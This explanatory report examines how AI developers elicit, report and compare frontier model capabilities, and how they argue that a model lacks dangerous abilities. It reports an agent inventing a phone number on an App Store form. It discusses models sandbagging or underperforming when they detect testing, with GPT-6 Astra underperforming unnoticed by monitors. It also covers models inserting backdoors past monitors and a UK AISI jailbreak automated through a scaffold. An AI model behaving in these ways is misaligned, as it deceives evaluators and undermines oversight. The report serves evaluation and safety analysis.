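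They propose adding what they call open-world evaluations. The evaluator chooses one or a few long tasks, preferably involving real services and users. People may help the agent past obstacles unrelated to the skill being tested. Experts then read the records closely to find out what the agent did and why, instead of calculating an average score. This would be too expensive for a large benchmark. One such project, in which Claude agents built a compiler (a program that turns source code into something a computer can run), cost about $20,000.

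Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent had to sign the app, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and get through its review, whereas a coding benchmark might have tested only whether the app worked. It succeeded with one avoidable human intervention, when it forgot where certain login details were stored. The project cost about $1,000, of which only $25 went on developing the app and the rest on repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review.

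The records also showed that the agent had invented a phone number for Apple's form. An automatic grader that checked only whether the app had reached the store would have missed this. Although the agent completed the task, the invented number matters to anyone considering giving such an agent real responsibilities.

One success is weak evidence of reliability. An agent that succeeds on 5% of attempts has a 5% chance of succeeding on its first, so a single success rules out, with 95% confidence, only success rates below 5%. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend also reporting measures such as the success rate per dollar where possible. They accept that a few runs aren't enough to rank models reliably, and that changes to the internet make later runs hard to compare with earlier ones.

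Human help can also inflate an agent's score. A person who points out a bug may have done the hardest part of the task, unlike one who only clears a CAPTCHA. Kapoor and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to document every intervention and release the records so that others can judge how much the help mattered. OpenAI set a stricter rule in its browser test of Astra, where experts could not give the model any ideas. This avoids the problem, but a skilled attacker working with the model might have achieved more.

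## How developers report, compare and qualify their results

Readers can allow for many errors in a score if they know how the developer ran the test. Developers disclose these details unevenly, even within one system card, and the gaps matter most when readers compare two companies' scores.

### What the cards disclose

The table compares how OpenAI and Anthropic described their tests in two cards published two days apart in September 2026.

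| Condition | GPT-6 Astra card | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 card |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | Codex for the browser and operating-system tests; not named for ExploitBench, ExploitGym or the AI-research tests | Named for many tests, including Claude Code for Terminal-Bench |
| Budget | Five hours for PostTrainBench Lite; a token cap of unstated size for ExploitGym | 1 million tokens for Humanity's Last Exam; 500 actions for OSWorld 2.0 |
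| Reasoning effort | Highest setting for the browser and operating-system tests; varied on ExploitBench | Maximum unless noted; several charts show every level |
| Attempts | Five per flaw on ExploitBench; one and four on SRE-Bench | Five per task unless noted; 10 or 15 on Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
| Model version | Helpful-only results for several biology tests | Final version unless noted, labelled Fable or Mythos |
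| Safeguards | Refusals counted separately in four biology tests | Fallback model named for several tests |
| Error ranges | Given for jailbreak tests; not given in the text for most capability scores | Standard errors or 95% intervals for many tests |

Anthropic's defaults make its capabilities chapter easier to use, because a reader can assume maximum effort and five trials unless told otherwise. OpenAI describes each test separately, so it may give the number of attempts for one test and the time limit for another. In his review of the GPT-5.6 card, Mowshowitz found that OpenAI left out a lot that Anthropic normally includes.

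Error ranges can matter a lot when a test is small. Astra's 78.05% on OpenAI's research debugging test corresponds to 32 of 41 bugs. If each bug is an independent trial, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 63% to 88%. OpenAI judged the score to be below its High level, but its description gives no number for that level, so readers can't compare the shortfall with the likely error.

The safeguard setting can affect results even more. With its ordinary safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a proof-of-concept exploit (code that demonstrates a flaw is real). With the permissions OpenAI gives vetted defenders, it completed 92%. Both figures are correct, but only the second is a useful measure of what the model can do.

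Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate sections on elicitation in its overview of frontier safety and in its chapters on cybersecurity and harmful manipulation. Each is about a page or less, in a report of more than 90 pages. These sections at least let readers look for the elicitation used in a particular kind of test. The chapter on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks has a separate section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance.

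When Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, it also published the score of a version trained on data that still included security material, a less common disclosure. This let readers see how much removing that material had lowered the released model's score.

Some releases have had much less documentation. In 2025, *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*, an article in Tom's Guide, described reports that arrived months late or not at all, and noted that xAI had missed its own deadline for a safety report on its Grok models. OpenAI did not rerun its safety tests on the Pro setting of GPT-5, which uses extra compute for parallel reasoning. It considered the ordinary reasoning model's results strong proxies. That assumption is weak for capability tests, because extra compute can raise scores substantially.

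Even detailed disclosures can contain mistakes. Two days after publishing its June card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic corrected figures in three sections that had labelled Fable as Mythos. It also corrected the reported effort level for Fable's best result on Vending-Bench, a business simulation, from maximum to high. OpenAI revised Astra's HealthBench scores nearly three weeks after publication because it had misconfigured the tests. Both companies recorded the changes in public logs.

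### The lower-bound caveat

In its introduction to Astra's capability tests, OpenAI says that it tried various prompts and scaffolds, but that "evaluations represent a lower bound on potential capabilities". More prompting, fine-tuning, longer runs, new kinds of interaction or a different scaffold might reveal more.

The caveat is true, but it applies equally to a test on which OpenAI made a huge effort and one on which it made very little. It also doesn't indicate how much higher than the score the true figure might be. On the test of predicting how well altered viral shells package, Astra scored 0.528, below the level of concern and almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.529. This might mean that the newer model is no better at the task, or that something in the set-up limits both models, and the caveat doesn't help a reader decide which.

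OpenAI's correction for refusals is more useful because it quantifies one possible error. The correction raised Astra's tacit-knowledge score above the level of concern, which shows how a caveat could change a decision, although two other tests were already above their levels.

Anthropic also qualifies its results with varying precision. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, it reports scores for both Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, which has stricter safeguards and scored about 5 points lower. On OSWorld 2.0, it gave Fable zero on any task where the safeguards intervened and notes that this probably lowered the score, but doesn't estimate by how much. On DeepSWE, a set of 113 long programming tasks, it found that hidden tests had rejected some valid solutions. It reports the official score of 67.4% without estimating how many of the failures were valid solutions.

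Other choices about how a test is run or graded can change scores by more than the gap between two models. Anthropic warns that scores on OfficeQA, which tests reasoning over old US Treasury documents, are highly sensitive to the scaffold. Databricks, which made the test, gave Fable 5 the documents as images and reported 57.9% on the harder questions. Anthropic gave extracted text to Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model, and reported 67.1%. On DRACO, a research benchmark, the choice of judge model can shift scores by 10 to 25 points, although the ranking of the systems stays the same.

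Uncertainty sometimes affects a developer's verdict. In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour from very low to low, citing increased uncertainty after incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. The company was responding to evidence that something had gone wrong, rather than to a standing warning that its tests might miss something.

A disagreement over GPT-6.2 Astra's biology capability shows why the size of the possible error matters. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's biology tests showed little progress since GPT-6 Astra, but Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator, found large improvements. SecureBio found a mixture of gains and losses, and two experts thought the model was weak at devising threats. Mowshowitz's best explanation is that the model detected it was being tested and did worse, deliberately or not. Different tasks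 or scaffolds could also explain the differences. Running the same model on one set of tasks in both evaluators' set-ups would show how much of the disagreement came from the set-ups.

Developers could quantify the lower-bound caveat in a similar way by rerunning a sample of failed tasks with several times the budget and a second scaffold, then reporting how many the model solved. This would still miss improvements that nobody had thought to try, but readers would have good reason to treat a score that rose by 1 point differently from one that rose by 20.

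### Taking a comparison table apart

Anthropic's summary table for Fable 5.1 includes a column for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic took most of its competitors' figures from their system cards or public leaderboards, and ran a few of the tests itself. The same chapter also contains results from outside companies that tested both models in a single scaffold:

| Benchmark | Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Who ran the tests | Scaffold |
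|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 55.8% | 37.3% | Anthropic for Fable; Sol's score from the public leaderboard | Claude Code for Fable, Codex CLI for Sol |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 52.6% | 22.4% | Anthropic for Fable; Sol's score from the public leaderboard | Claude Code for Fable, Codex CLI for Sol |
| FrontierSWE v2 | 0.57 | 0.32 | Proximal for both | Proximal's own |
| CursorBench 3.2.0 | 73.4% | 67.2% | Cursor for both | Cursor's own |

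Chance is unlikely to explain Fable's 18.5-point lead on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Anthropic ran Fable 15 times on each of the 66 tasks and reports standard errors of 1.6 to 2 points for the Claude models. Treating every attempt as independent would give 1.6 points for Fable. But repeated attempts at one task provide less information about other tasks than attempts at different tasks would. In the worst case, where a model always or never solves a given task, the standard error of its score would be about 6 points, and the lead would still be about twice the lead's own standard error.

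The table therefore supports the claim that Fable in Claude Code beats Sol in Codex CLI on this sort of work, but it doesn't show that the model accounts for the whole lead. Fable also leads in both tests that use a shared scaffold, which makes it much more likely that Fable is the better model for programming. Those tests don't show how large its lead is in general, because their tasks and scoring rules differ and a shared scaffold may still suit one model better.

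Fable 5.1 leads Anthropic's Opus 5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0 by 3.5 points, 55.8% to 52.3%. Each score has a standard error of 1.6 points, so the difference has a standard error of about 2.3 points and could easily be due to chance. This comparison is fairer than the one with Sol because both models ran in the same scaffold, but it is much less conclusive because the difference is smaller.

The source of a score can change the ranking. On Terminal-Bench-Science, Anthropic measured 24.7% for Fable 5, ahead of the leaderboard's 22.4% for Sol. The leaderboard lists Fable 5 at 21.4%, behind Sol. Anthropic reasonably attributes the gap between the two Fable 5 scores to noise, but noise that large means the table can't show which model is better at these tasks.

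Changing the version of a benchmark can have the same effect. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Sol scored 92% and Mythos 5 scored 88%. Mowshowitz doubted that this lead was typical and thought the rest of Sol's card showed a model still less capable than Mythos. On version 4.0, Sol scored 37% and Mythos 5 scored 45%. Anthropic found that scores on earlier versions depended heavily on time limits and computing resources, a problem the new version mostly corrects. The new version's tasks are also harder, so the reversal can't be attributed to the corrections alone.

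Two scores on OSWorld 2.0 can measure different things. Anthropic reports 77.9% for Fable 5.1 when tasks earn partial credit, and 41.7% when the agent must pass every checkpoint. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* gives a single figure for Astra, 72.6%. Fable appears to be ahead if that figure includes partial credit, but Astra is far ahead if it doesn't. Anthropic also used a later release of the tasks and warns against comparing its results with those from earlier releases. It left Sol's entry blank in its table, which was better than filling it with an incompatible number.

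Comparisons between models also need to account for whether each model could use tools. On Chartography, which tests how well models read specialised charts, Fable 5.1 scored 42.6% without tools and 86.2% when it could crop and analyse the image with code. Sol's published score came from a run without tools, so it is comparable only to Fable's 42.6%.

Comparisons with a developer's own earlier models can have similar problems. Between the Sol and Astra cards, OpenAI changed its ExploitBench scoring and the software that runs the test. It says these changes raise scores slightly, so comparing Sol's figure from the old card with Astra's from the new one exaggerates the improvement. OpenAI also warns that its comparison figures for older models may come from later versions of those models than the ones it originally tested.

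When a test changes, the best way to keep scores comparable is to run the old models again. Anthropic did this for Fable 5 and Opus 5 when the OSWorld tasks changed. METR did the same after it expanded its set of tasks and moved to new testing software. OpenAI cites METR's approach as a good use of a standard set-up, since a difference in scores should then reflect the systems rather than a change in the test.

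### Choosing favourable comparisons

A developer whose figures are all accurate can still mislead readers through its choice of rivals, tests and units. When GPT-6 Astra was released, TNW (2026) objected that OpenAI was comparing it with OpenAI's previous model instead of the latest models from Anthropic and Google. In the sections of the system card that assess dangerous capabilities, OpenAI does mainly compare Astra with its own models. TNW's objection is weak when applied to a safety assessment, which needs to establish what Astra can do regardless of what rivals can do, but it is better when applied to a product launch, where customers are choosing between companies.

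When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November, it reported that the model beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at 5% of the cost. For Cognition's FrontierCode 2.0, the launch text instead compares two OpenAI models, GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic had recently reported that Fable 5.2 led GPT-6 Astra on that test. Some of the other gains OpenAI reports are on its own benchmarks, which makes them harder for outsiders to check.

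The choice of unit can also make the same result look larger or smaller. On Anthropic's CVE Rediscovery test, Mythos 5.2 scored 89.6% and Opus 5.5 scored 81.3%. The difference is 8.3 percentage points, which Help Net Security describes as a 10.2% relative increase. Mythos 5.2 missed 10.4% of the flaws and Opus 5.5 missed 18.7%, a reduction of about 44%. All three figures are correct, but a reader who sees only the last could think the models are much further apart than they are.

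Anthropic also cites an unnamed security firm's finding that every other frontier model it tested missed one in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos found. This could be an important practical advantage. But without the list of models, their scaffolds and the number of attempts, readers can't tell whether the other models lacked the skill or were tested under less favorable conditions.

Anthropic also publishes some comparisons that its models lose. Its summary table shows Sol ahead of Fable 5.1 on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-2, by 92.5% to 90.0%, and it reports that Fable 5.1 scored 2.6 points below Fable 5 on the main set of FrontierCode tasks. On BenchCAD, which tests computer-aided design, Anthropic noticed that the grader rejected a valid output format used by GPT-5.5 and reported a fix that could help its competitor. These examples make the tables more credible, though they don't show that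 the overall selection of comparisons is fair.

### OpenAI's scheme of claims

In May 2026, OpenAI proposed that outside evaluators first state what they want a result to show, then choose a set-up to match. They should use the strongest credible set-up for a claim about capability and a fixed one for a controlled comparison. When they report on capability, they should also explain why their set-up represents what a capable user could achieve. If they give each model a different scaffold that suits it, they should call the result a comparison of systems or of performance under strong elicitation. That description would fit Anthropic's Terminal-Bench comparison well.

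The scheme also covers claims that safeguards can resist an attack. To test such a claim, the evaluator should give the attacker the strongest credible methods within a stated budget, including a custom scaffold. UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that drew harmful answers to many different cyber requests. It then used Codex to build a scaffold that repeated the jailbreak automatically throughout a long task. A test with only simple prompts could have missed how often this attack worked and how much harm it could do.

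OpenAI asks for evidence to support each claim. An evaluation report should describe the model, reasoning setting, tools, scaffold and safeguards. It should give the limits on turns, tokens, attempts, time and cost, and the expected cost per success where relevant. It should also explain how the evaluator checked for cheating, refusals, contamination, broken tasks and sandbagging, and how any confirmed cases affected the score. Evaluators may withhold details for security or confidentiality.

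OpenAI now asks those who measure its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline in Codex, and gives them guidance on getting the best performance. This reduces the risk that an outside group will underestimate a model by testing it through a bare interface. But it also makes testers partly dependent on the developer's view of good elicitation, so results from an independent scaffold remain useful.

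OpenAI wrote the scheme for outside evaluations, but its own Astra card is a reasonable test of whether the company follows its own advice. It does so best in its work on safeguards. OpenAI describes the attackers' access to the model's private reasoning and safeguard policies, and estimates that one part of the automated search used 200,000 GPU-hours. It acknowledges that this excludes the computing used by the attacking models. OpenAI also checked whether a successful jailbreak left the model able to do the harmful task well. Four outside organisations looked for jailbreaks too, and none found one that met OpenAI's criteria, although OpenAI's own searches found some that it then had to address.

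SecureBio also tested Astra's capability and safeguards separately. It tested capability with OpenAI's production classifiers off. For safeguards, it used a protected version, which refused 82.9% of the requests it was supposed to refuse and allowed 95.3% of harmless ones. If SecureBio had combined the two tests, it could not have told whether the model failed a biology task because it lacked the skill or because a safeguard blocked it.

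The capability tests follow the scheme less consistently. OpenAI explains its concerns about contamination in detail and shows how refusals affect biology scores. But it doesn't label each test with the claim it is meant to support, and its descriptions often omit the scaffold or budget. It doesn't mention whether Irregular and SecureBio ran the recommended baseline in Codex when it summarizes their results. It gives Astra's cost per success in Irregular's tests only relative to Sol's, with no dollar figure, so readers can't judge whether an attack would be affordable.

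In November's GPT-6.2 card, OpenAI labelled its AI-research tests by stage rather than by claim. In the passages Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI calls research debugging and KernelGen "Initial Stage" evaluations and the other three "Secondary Stage". These labels give readers some idea of each test's role, but readers still need to know the scaffold and budget to judge how strong the evidence is.

### What the law requires

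The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, offers developers a voluntary way to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter addresses under-elicitation by committing signatories to state-of-the-art elicitation, including prompting, fine-tuning, and suitable scaffolds, tools and computing budgets. Their elicitation must at least match what relevant attackers could realistically do, and they must try to reduce the risk that a model deceives the evaluator.

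Signatories describe their evaluations in a report to the EU's AI Office. They publish a summary only when this is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks, so outsiders may never see enough detail to judge how thorough the elicitation was.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, puts more emphasis on publication. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and how much outside evaluators took part. The developer may redact information to protect trade secrets or security. The law sets no standard for elicitation and doesn't specifically require a developer to publish its scaffold, token budget or number of attempts.

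Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework describes how the company meets both sets of rules. Anthropic also engages outside evaluators under the framework, and their findings contribute to its decisions about risk and release.

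## Concluding from test results that a model lacks a capability

A developer that wants to leave out its strongest safeguards has to argue that its model can't do something dangerous. A failed test is only the start of that argument, which needs four premises:

- The model really failed the test.
- The test was easier than the dangerous task, so a model that could do the dangerous task would have passed.
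- The evaluator drew out at least as much ability as anyone else could now.
- The model fell far enough short to leave room for later improvements in prompts, scaffolds and training.

If one of these is false, the model may still lack the capability, but the test hasn't shown it.

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, illustrates similar reasoning. Suppose a company worries that a model will put backdoors, or hidden ways in, into its code. Because the company can't wait to see how many appear, it writes programming problems in which the model tries to slip a backdoor past the company's monitors, and has a team push the model to do its best. It then uses the results to estimate the most harm the model could do in real use. The accuracy of the estimate is limited by the team's effort and by how closely the problems resemble the real work.

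### Choosing a test the model would have to pass

To show that a model failed because it lacks a capability, an evaluator needs enough attempts to rule out a low but useful success rate, a task that someone else has solved, and transcripts that show no refusals or software faults.

It is harder to show that a test is easier than the dangerous task itself. Developers usually test one skill that the task requires. Anthropic, for example, has the model predict whether altered viral shells will package properly, using only its own reasoning. To pass, it must beat the score of ESM-2, a model trained on protein sequences. Anthropic considers this skill necessary but not sufficient for designing new viral shells, so a model that failed would probably be a long way from designing one alone.

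Mythos 5.1 scored above the test's threshold, so the test could no longer help Anthropic rule out the capability. Anthropic had to rely more on experts who thought the model lacked new ideas and strategic judgement, which are much harder to score.

Even if Claude had failed, the argument would have had a gap, because an attacker could get a necessary skill from another tool. For example, they could use ESM-2 for the predictions and Claude for everything else.

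A task that is easier for people may not be easier for a model. Redwood Research points out that agents on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did. An agent that works so differently could fail a task people find simple and still manage one they find difficult. It would be better to test many models on both tasks. If those that pass the harder task nearly always pass the easier one, then failing the easier one is stronger evidence that a model cannot do the harder one.

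### Stronger users and models that hold back

An evaluator has to consider that other people might get better results from the model, and that the model might have performed below its ability in the tests.

Redwood Research suggests comparing the labour and skill of a developer's testers with those of the people who might misuse the model. If a developer hires 100 full-time contractors to get the most out of a model, they probably outnumber the lone terrorists it is worried about, and each is probably more skilled. When someone publishes a better scaffold, the contractors can use it too. This approach works while the developer controls the weights and can repeat the tests, but not for open-weight models, because no team can stand in for everyone who might improve the model over the following years.

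If a model might be sandbagging, the developer can test a helpful-only version, list the reasons the model might underperform, such as an aversion to harm, and argue that the training removed them. This argument is plausible if the model underperforms across many tasks, because the habit will have come up often in training. It is much less plausible if the model holds back only on the few tasks that matter most, so the developer also has to argue that such selective sandbagging is unlikely.

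Redwood Research proposes three kinds of evidence that poor test results reflect a real lack of capability. The model may be unable to think of sandbagging as a strategy, its scores may follow the trend set by earlier models, and it may do better on easy problems than on hard ones, as models usually do. Redwood Research thought the models of the time were not capable enough to sandbag so selectively. That argument is now much weaker, since GPT-6 Astra could underperform when instructed to without OpenAI's monitors reliably noticing. Trends also provide little evidence when a new ability is hard to predict.

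The developer can also fine-tune the model on the dangerous skill, using some tasks for training and others for the test. Suppose the model sandbags on only one of ten tasks, and the developer randomly assigns five to training and five to the test. There is a 50% chance that the sandbagged task ends up in the test group, in which case the model is never trained on it. Training on the test tasks would avoid this problem, but might teach the model a skill it didn't have.

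Fine-tuning on human demonstrations could also make a model worse if its best strategy is one that no person would use. Reinforcement learning lets the model find its own strategy, but only if the grader can recognise good work.

### Safety margins

METR's early elicitation guidelines deal with future improvements by adding a safety margin to the measured score. The difficulty is choosing its size.

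Suppose a developer sets its limit at 50% and the model scores 30%. In METR's experiment with GPT-4, METR's work on prompts and tools added 8 points, while OpenAI's post-training had added 26. Adding a margin of 8 points would bring the score to 38%, still safely below the limit, but adding 26 would bring it to 56%. A developer that keeps its weights private can make a case for the smaller margin, but one that releases them should use the larger because outsiders can train the model further.

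One objection is that gains vary too much for a margin measured on one model to apply to another. The score on Moonshot's exploit tasks rose by 57 points between Kimi K3 and the strongest version of K3.1 Pro, which used the same base model. Changing only the scaffold raised Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score by 37 points.

The margin's units are also a problem. On an all-or-nothing test, a model that nearly succeeded and one that couldn't begin can both score 0%, and the same margin can't be right for both. Multiplying a model's time horizon may make more sense than adding points to its percentage score. But UK AISI found that a larger token budget alone lengthened the best models' hacking horizons about sevenfold, and few capable models would stay below a threshold if their horizons were multiplied by seven.

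With a margin wide enough for all these cases, developers could rule out few capabilities and would have to add safeguards to some models that didn't need them. The cost of those safeguards doesn't justify a narrower margin, because it isn't evidence about the model. Developers can reduce the margin legitimately by testing with larger budgets and several scaffolds, and by repeating the tests often. If the weights are secure, the margin then only has to cover improvements between one test and the next.

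### Anthropic's case that Mythos 5.1 is below the threshold

Anthropic's models can cross its policy's threshold for automated AI research in either of two ways. They could become able to replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Or AI could dramatically accelerate progress, which Anthropic assesses by looking for a sustained doubling in the pace of progress that it can attribute to AI.

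Recent models had already beaten the best human results on many of Anthropic's automated research tests. Anthropic no longer gives those tests much weight, and it didn't run them on Mythos 5.1. Its case rests mainly on staff experience, with support from an internal test called CoBench, a capability index and confidential measures of research speed.

**Staff experience.** Anthropic's staff used Mythos 5.1 extensively before release, and the company concluded that the model was not close to replacing them, especially the senior ones. This evidence avoids several common causes of under-elicitation. Staff can give the model real work, choose their own tools, let it run as long as it is useful and correct it when it goes wrong. They also want it to succeed, because that saves them time.

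But staff may not have learned how to get the best results from a new model in the weeks before release, and they may never give it tasks they expect it to fail. Their impressions are also hard for outsiders to check, because Anthropic describes the model's weaknesses in general terms and quotes no examples.

Anthropic had used staff opinion more formally in February, for Claude Opus 4.6. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. One question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffold or tools. Allowing for those improvements adds a safety margin, but each employee has to guess how much they would help.

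METR (2026) thought the survey provided little evidence. The sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, partly because of its own tests and the absence of any public report of the model automating a key field. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the original report alone.

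**CoBench.** This test is closer to the argument this section began with, which relies on a model failing at something easier than the real job. Anthropic gives the model the code, logs, internal messages and documents that existed at a past moment in the company's history. The model must find the root cause of a problem that Anthropic's engineers later solved, and another model grades its answer against the cause they found.

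Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and possibly much more. Finding the cause of a known problem is only part of a researcher's job, so a model that can't do it reliably can't do the whole job. Because Anthropic states this threshold, readers can see what result would have changed this part of the argument. But the threshold is Anthropic's own estimate, and the grading model could reject a correct diagnosis that doesn't match the engineers'.

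Mythos 5.1 fell short of 85%. It scored better than Mythos 5 but slightly worse than Opus 5, although Anthropic's staff found it somewhat more useful than Opus 5 for this kind of work. Anthropic suggests that Mythos 5.1 may have run shorter investigations for the same token budget, but doesn't think this affected the score much.

That may be right, but an agent that stops investigating too soon is a familiar case of under-elicitation. On ExploitBench, Anthropic told the same model to keep trying whenever it stopped early, which raised its score slightly. Doing the same on CoBench would show how much of the shortfall came from stopping early, but Anthropic reports no such run.

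The Anthropic ECI (AECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one number. It is Anthropic's version of an index created by Epoch AI, with the score of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024, fixed at 130. To estimate the uncertainty, Anthropic recalculated the index 100 times, each time using a random 80% of the benchmarks.

| Model | AECI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 159.46 | 156.30 to 165.46 |
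| Opus 5 | 160.73 | 157.35 to 167.11 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 161.98 | 158.20 to 169.00 |

The intervals overlap so much that the index provides little evidence about which model is best. It mainly shows how quickly Anthropic's models are improving. Mythos 5.1 is above the trend set by models before April's Mythos Preview, by about as much as other recent models of its class. Anthropic interpreted this as a single jump with Mythos Preview, after which progress returned to its earlier pace.

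An index built from benchmarks also has the benchmarks' faults. Small token budgets tend to understate the capability of newer models more than that of older ones, which could hide some of the acceleration Anthropic was looking for. The trend would be unaffected if every score were too low by the same amount. The index is also delayed, because any speedup in research from Mythos 5.1 will show in the models that come after it. Anthropic acknowledges that very recent acceleration would be hard to detect with its measures of research speed.

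Overall, the evidence is fairly good that Mythos 5.1 could not replace Anthropic's researchers. Daily use is a demanding test, and the gap seems too large for a better prompt to close. Anthropic's later measurements are consistent with this conclusion. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that by August Claude could complete most of a task from a high-level request, with human oversight, in 26% of the AI research work that Anthropic measured, but was not fully autonomous in any area. The figure had been below 1% in February, so the gap may close soon.

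The case against dramatic acceleration is much weaker because the estimate was so close to the limit. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had not yet sped up its research by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, although it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, which is close enough to 2 that ordinary measurement uncertainty could put the true value on either side.

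Anthropic's approach therefore removes some causes of under-elicitation, such as small budgets and artificial tasks, but it depends heavily on judgement. Staff decide whether the model seems close to replacing them, and the company decides how much of its progress to attribute to AI. These judgements may be better evidence than a saturated benchmark, but outsiders can't check them as they could check a benchmark result, by rerunning the test with a larger budget.

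### When OpenAI could not rule out a capability

OpenAI took a different approach to Astra's hacking ability. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that the model had reached its Critical threshold. It had concluded this the night before, after a few days of strong results and advice from experts, but had not yet shown that Astra met the threshold's definition.

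Before it had a final answer, OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, isolated its test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and strengthened protection of the model's weights. It also began monitoring all agentic use of the model for risky actions, including during training and evaluation, and planned tests with government agencies and outside safety organisations.

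OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published 25 days later, concluded that Astra was Critical, based on benchmarks and on the model's attacks on a hardened browser and operating system. OpenAI had delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards. In its tests of attempts to get around those safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had also paused some frontier training for two weeks in response to the attack on Hugging Face, which did not involve Astra.

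If OpenAI had treated Astra as safe until someone proved otherwise, the model could have spent those 25 days inside the company under weaker controls. Waiting for proof is especially risky when it requires an expert-supervised test lasting more than a day, because the model has the ability before anyone has set up the test. The precaution would have wasted some time if Astra had turned out to be below the threshold, but OpenAI could have relaxed the controls afterwards.

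The difference between the companies is smaller in other areas. Anthropic finds it hard to tell whether Mythos 5.1 could significantly help someone with basic training make a known biological or chemical weapon, so it applies safeguards as if the model could. Acting without certainty is easier when a company already has suitable safeguards. For automated research, the obvious precaution is to slow down work the company badly wants to do, which gives the company a stronger incentive to conclude that a model is below the threshold.

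### What outside evaluators add

METR assessed Mythos 5.1 before release, with ten working days of access to the model and its visible reasoning. Anthropic includes the findings in its system card. METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It also ran three tests of its own and used another source, which it could not disclose, to become more confident about the upper limit of the model's ability.

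METR concluded that Mythos 5.1 could probably not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, though it would noticeably speed up researchers. It based this mainly on the model's weaker results on the tests that needed judgement. This is useful outside support for Anthropic's view. But if Anthropic's 212 scores were too low, METR's starting point was too low as well. METR also said that it was not checking whether the model had crossed any particular threshold.

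Anthropic's August risk report also covers misalignment, the danger that a model will act against its developer's intentions. In October, METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agreed that this risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. Under-elicitation would therefore weaken the safety case directly, since a model with hidden abilities could do more harm than the reviewers assumed. The reviewers had only Anthropic's internal report to work from, so they could not test for hidden abilities themselves. Anthropic could also have blocked publication, though it made no redactions.

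METR had much wider access for a separate study of how quickly Anthropic was progressing. Between 12 August and 29 October, it received benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal data on training, and interviewed about 15 employees. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

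Access to unreleased models changed the apparent trend in the capability index. In September, Anthropic had described a single jump followed by a return to the old pace. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's data included three unreleased models that had finished training between July and October. With these included, METR estimated that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that a single jump was a reasonable reading of the public models but is untenable given the internal ones.

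The index alone doesn't settle the question. Brinsa notes that the interval covers only uncertainty in the models' scores. When METR tried different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well. METR's conclusion also depended on other evidence, most of which Anthropic redacted.

Staff impressions are just as hard to convert into a rate of progress. In informal polls in October, employees using the strongest internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains how this could be consistent with a pace that has only doubled. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study. She assumes that labour and the computing power available for experiments contribute equally to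 research:

research speed = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

Cotra estimates that algorithmic research has to go two to three times as fast to double overall progress, because training compute contributes too. If computing power stays the same, that takes four to nine times as much labour, and more as the easy discoveries run out. The formula behind these figures is a rough simplification, but it shows why employees could feel far faster while the company was still close to its threshold of 2.

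METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra goes further and thinks Anthropic has crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic wrote in a filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" that threshold.

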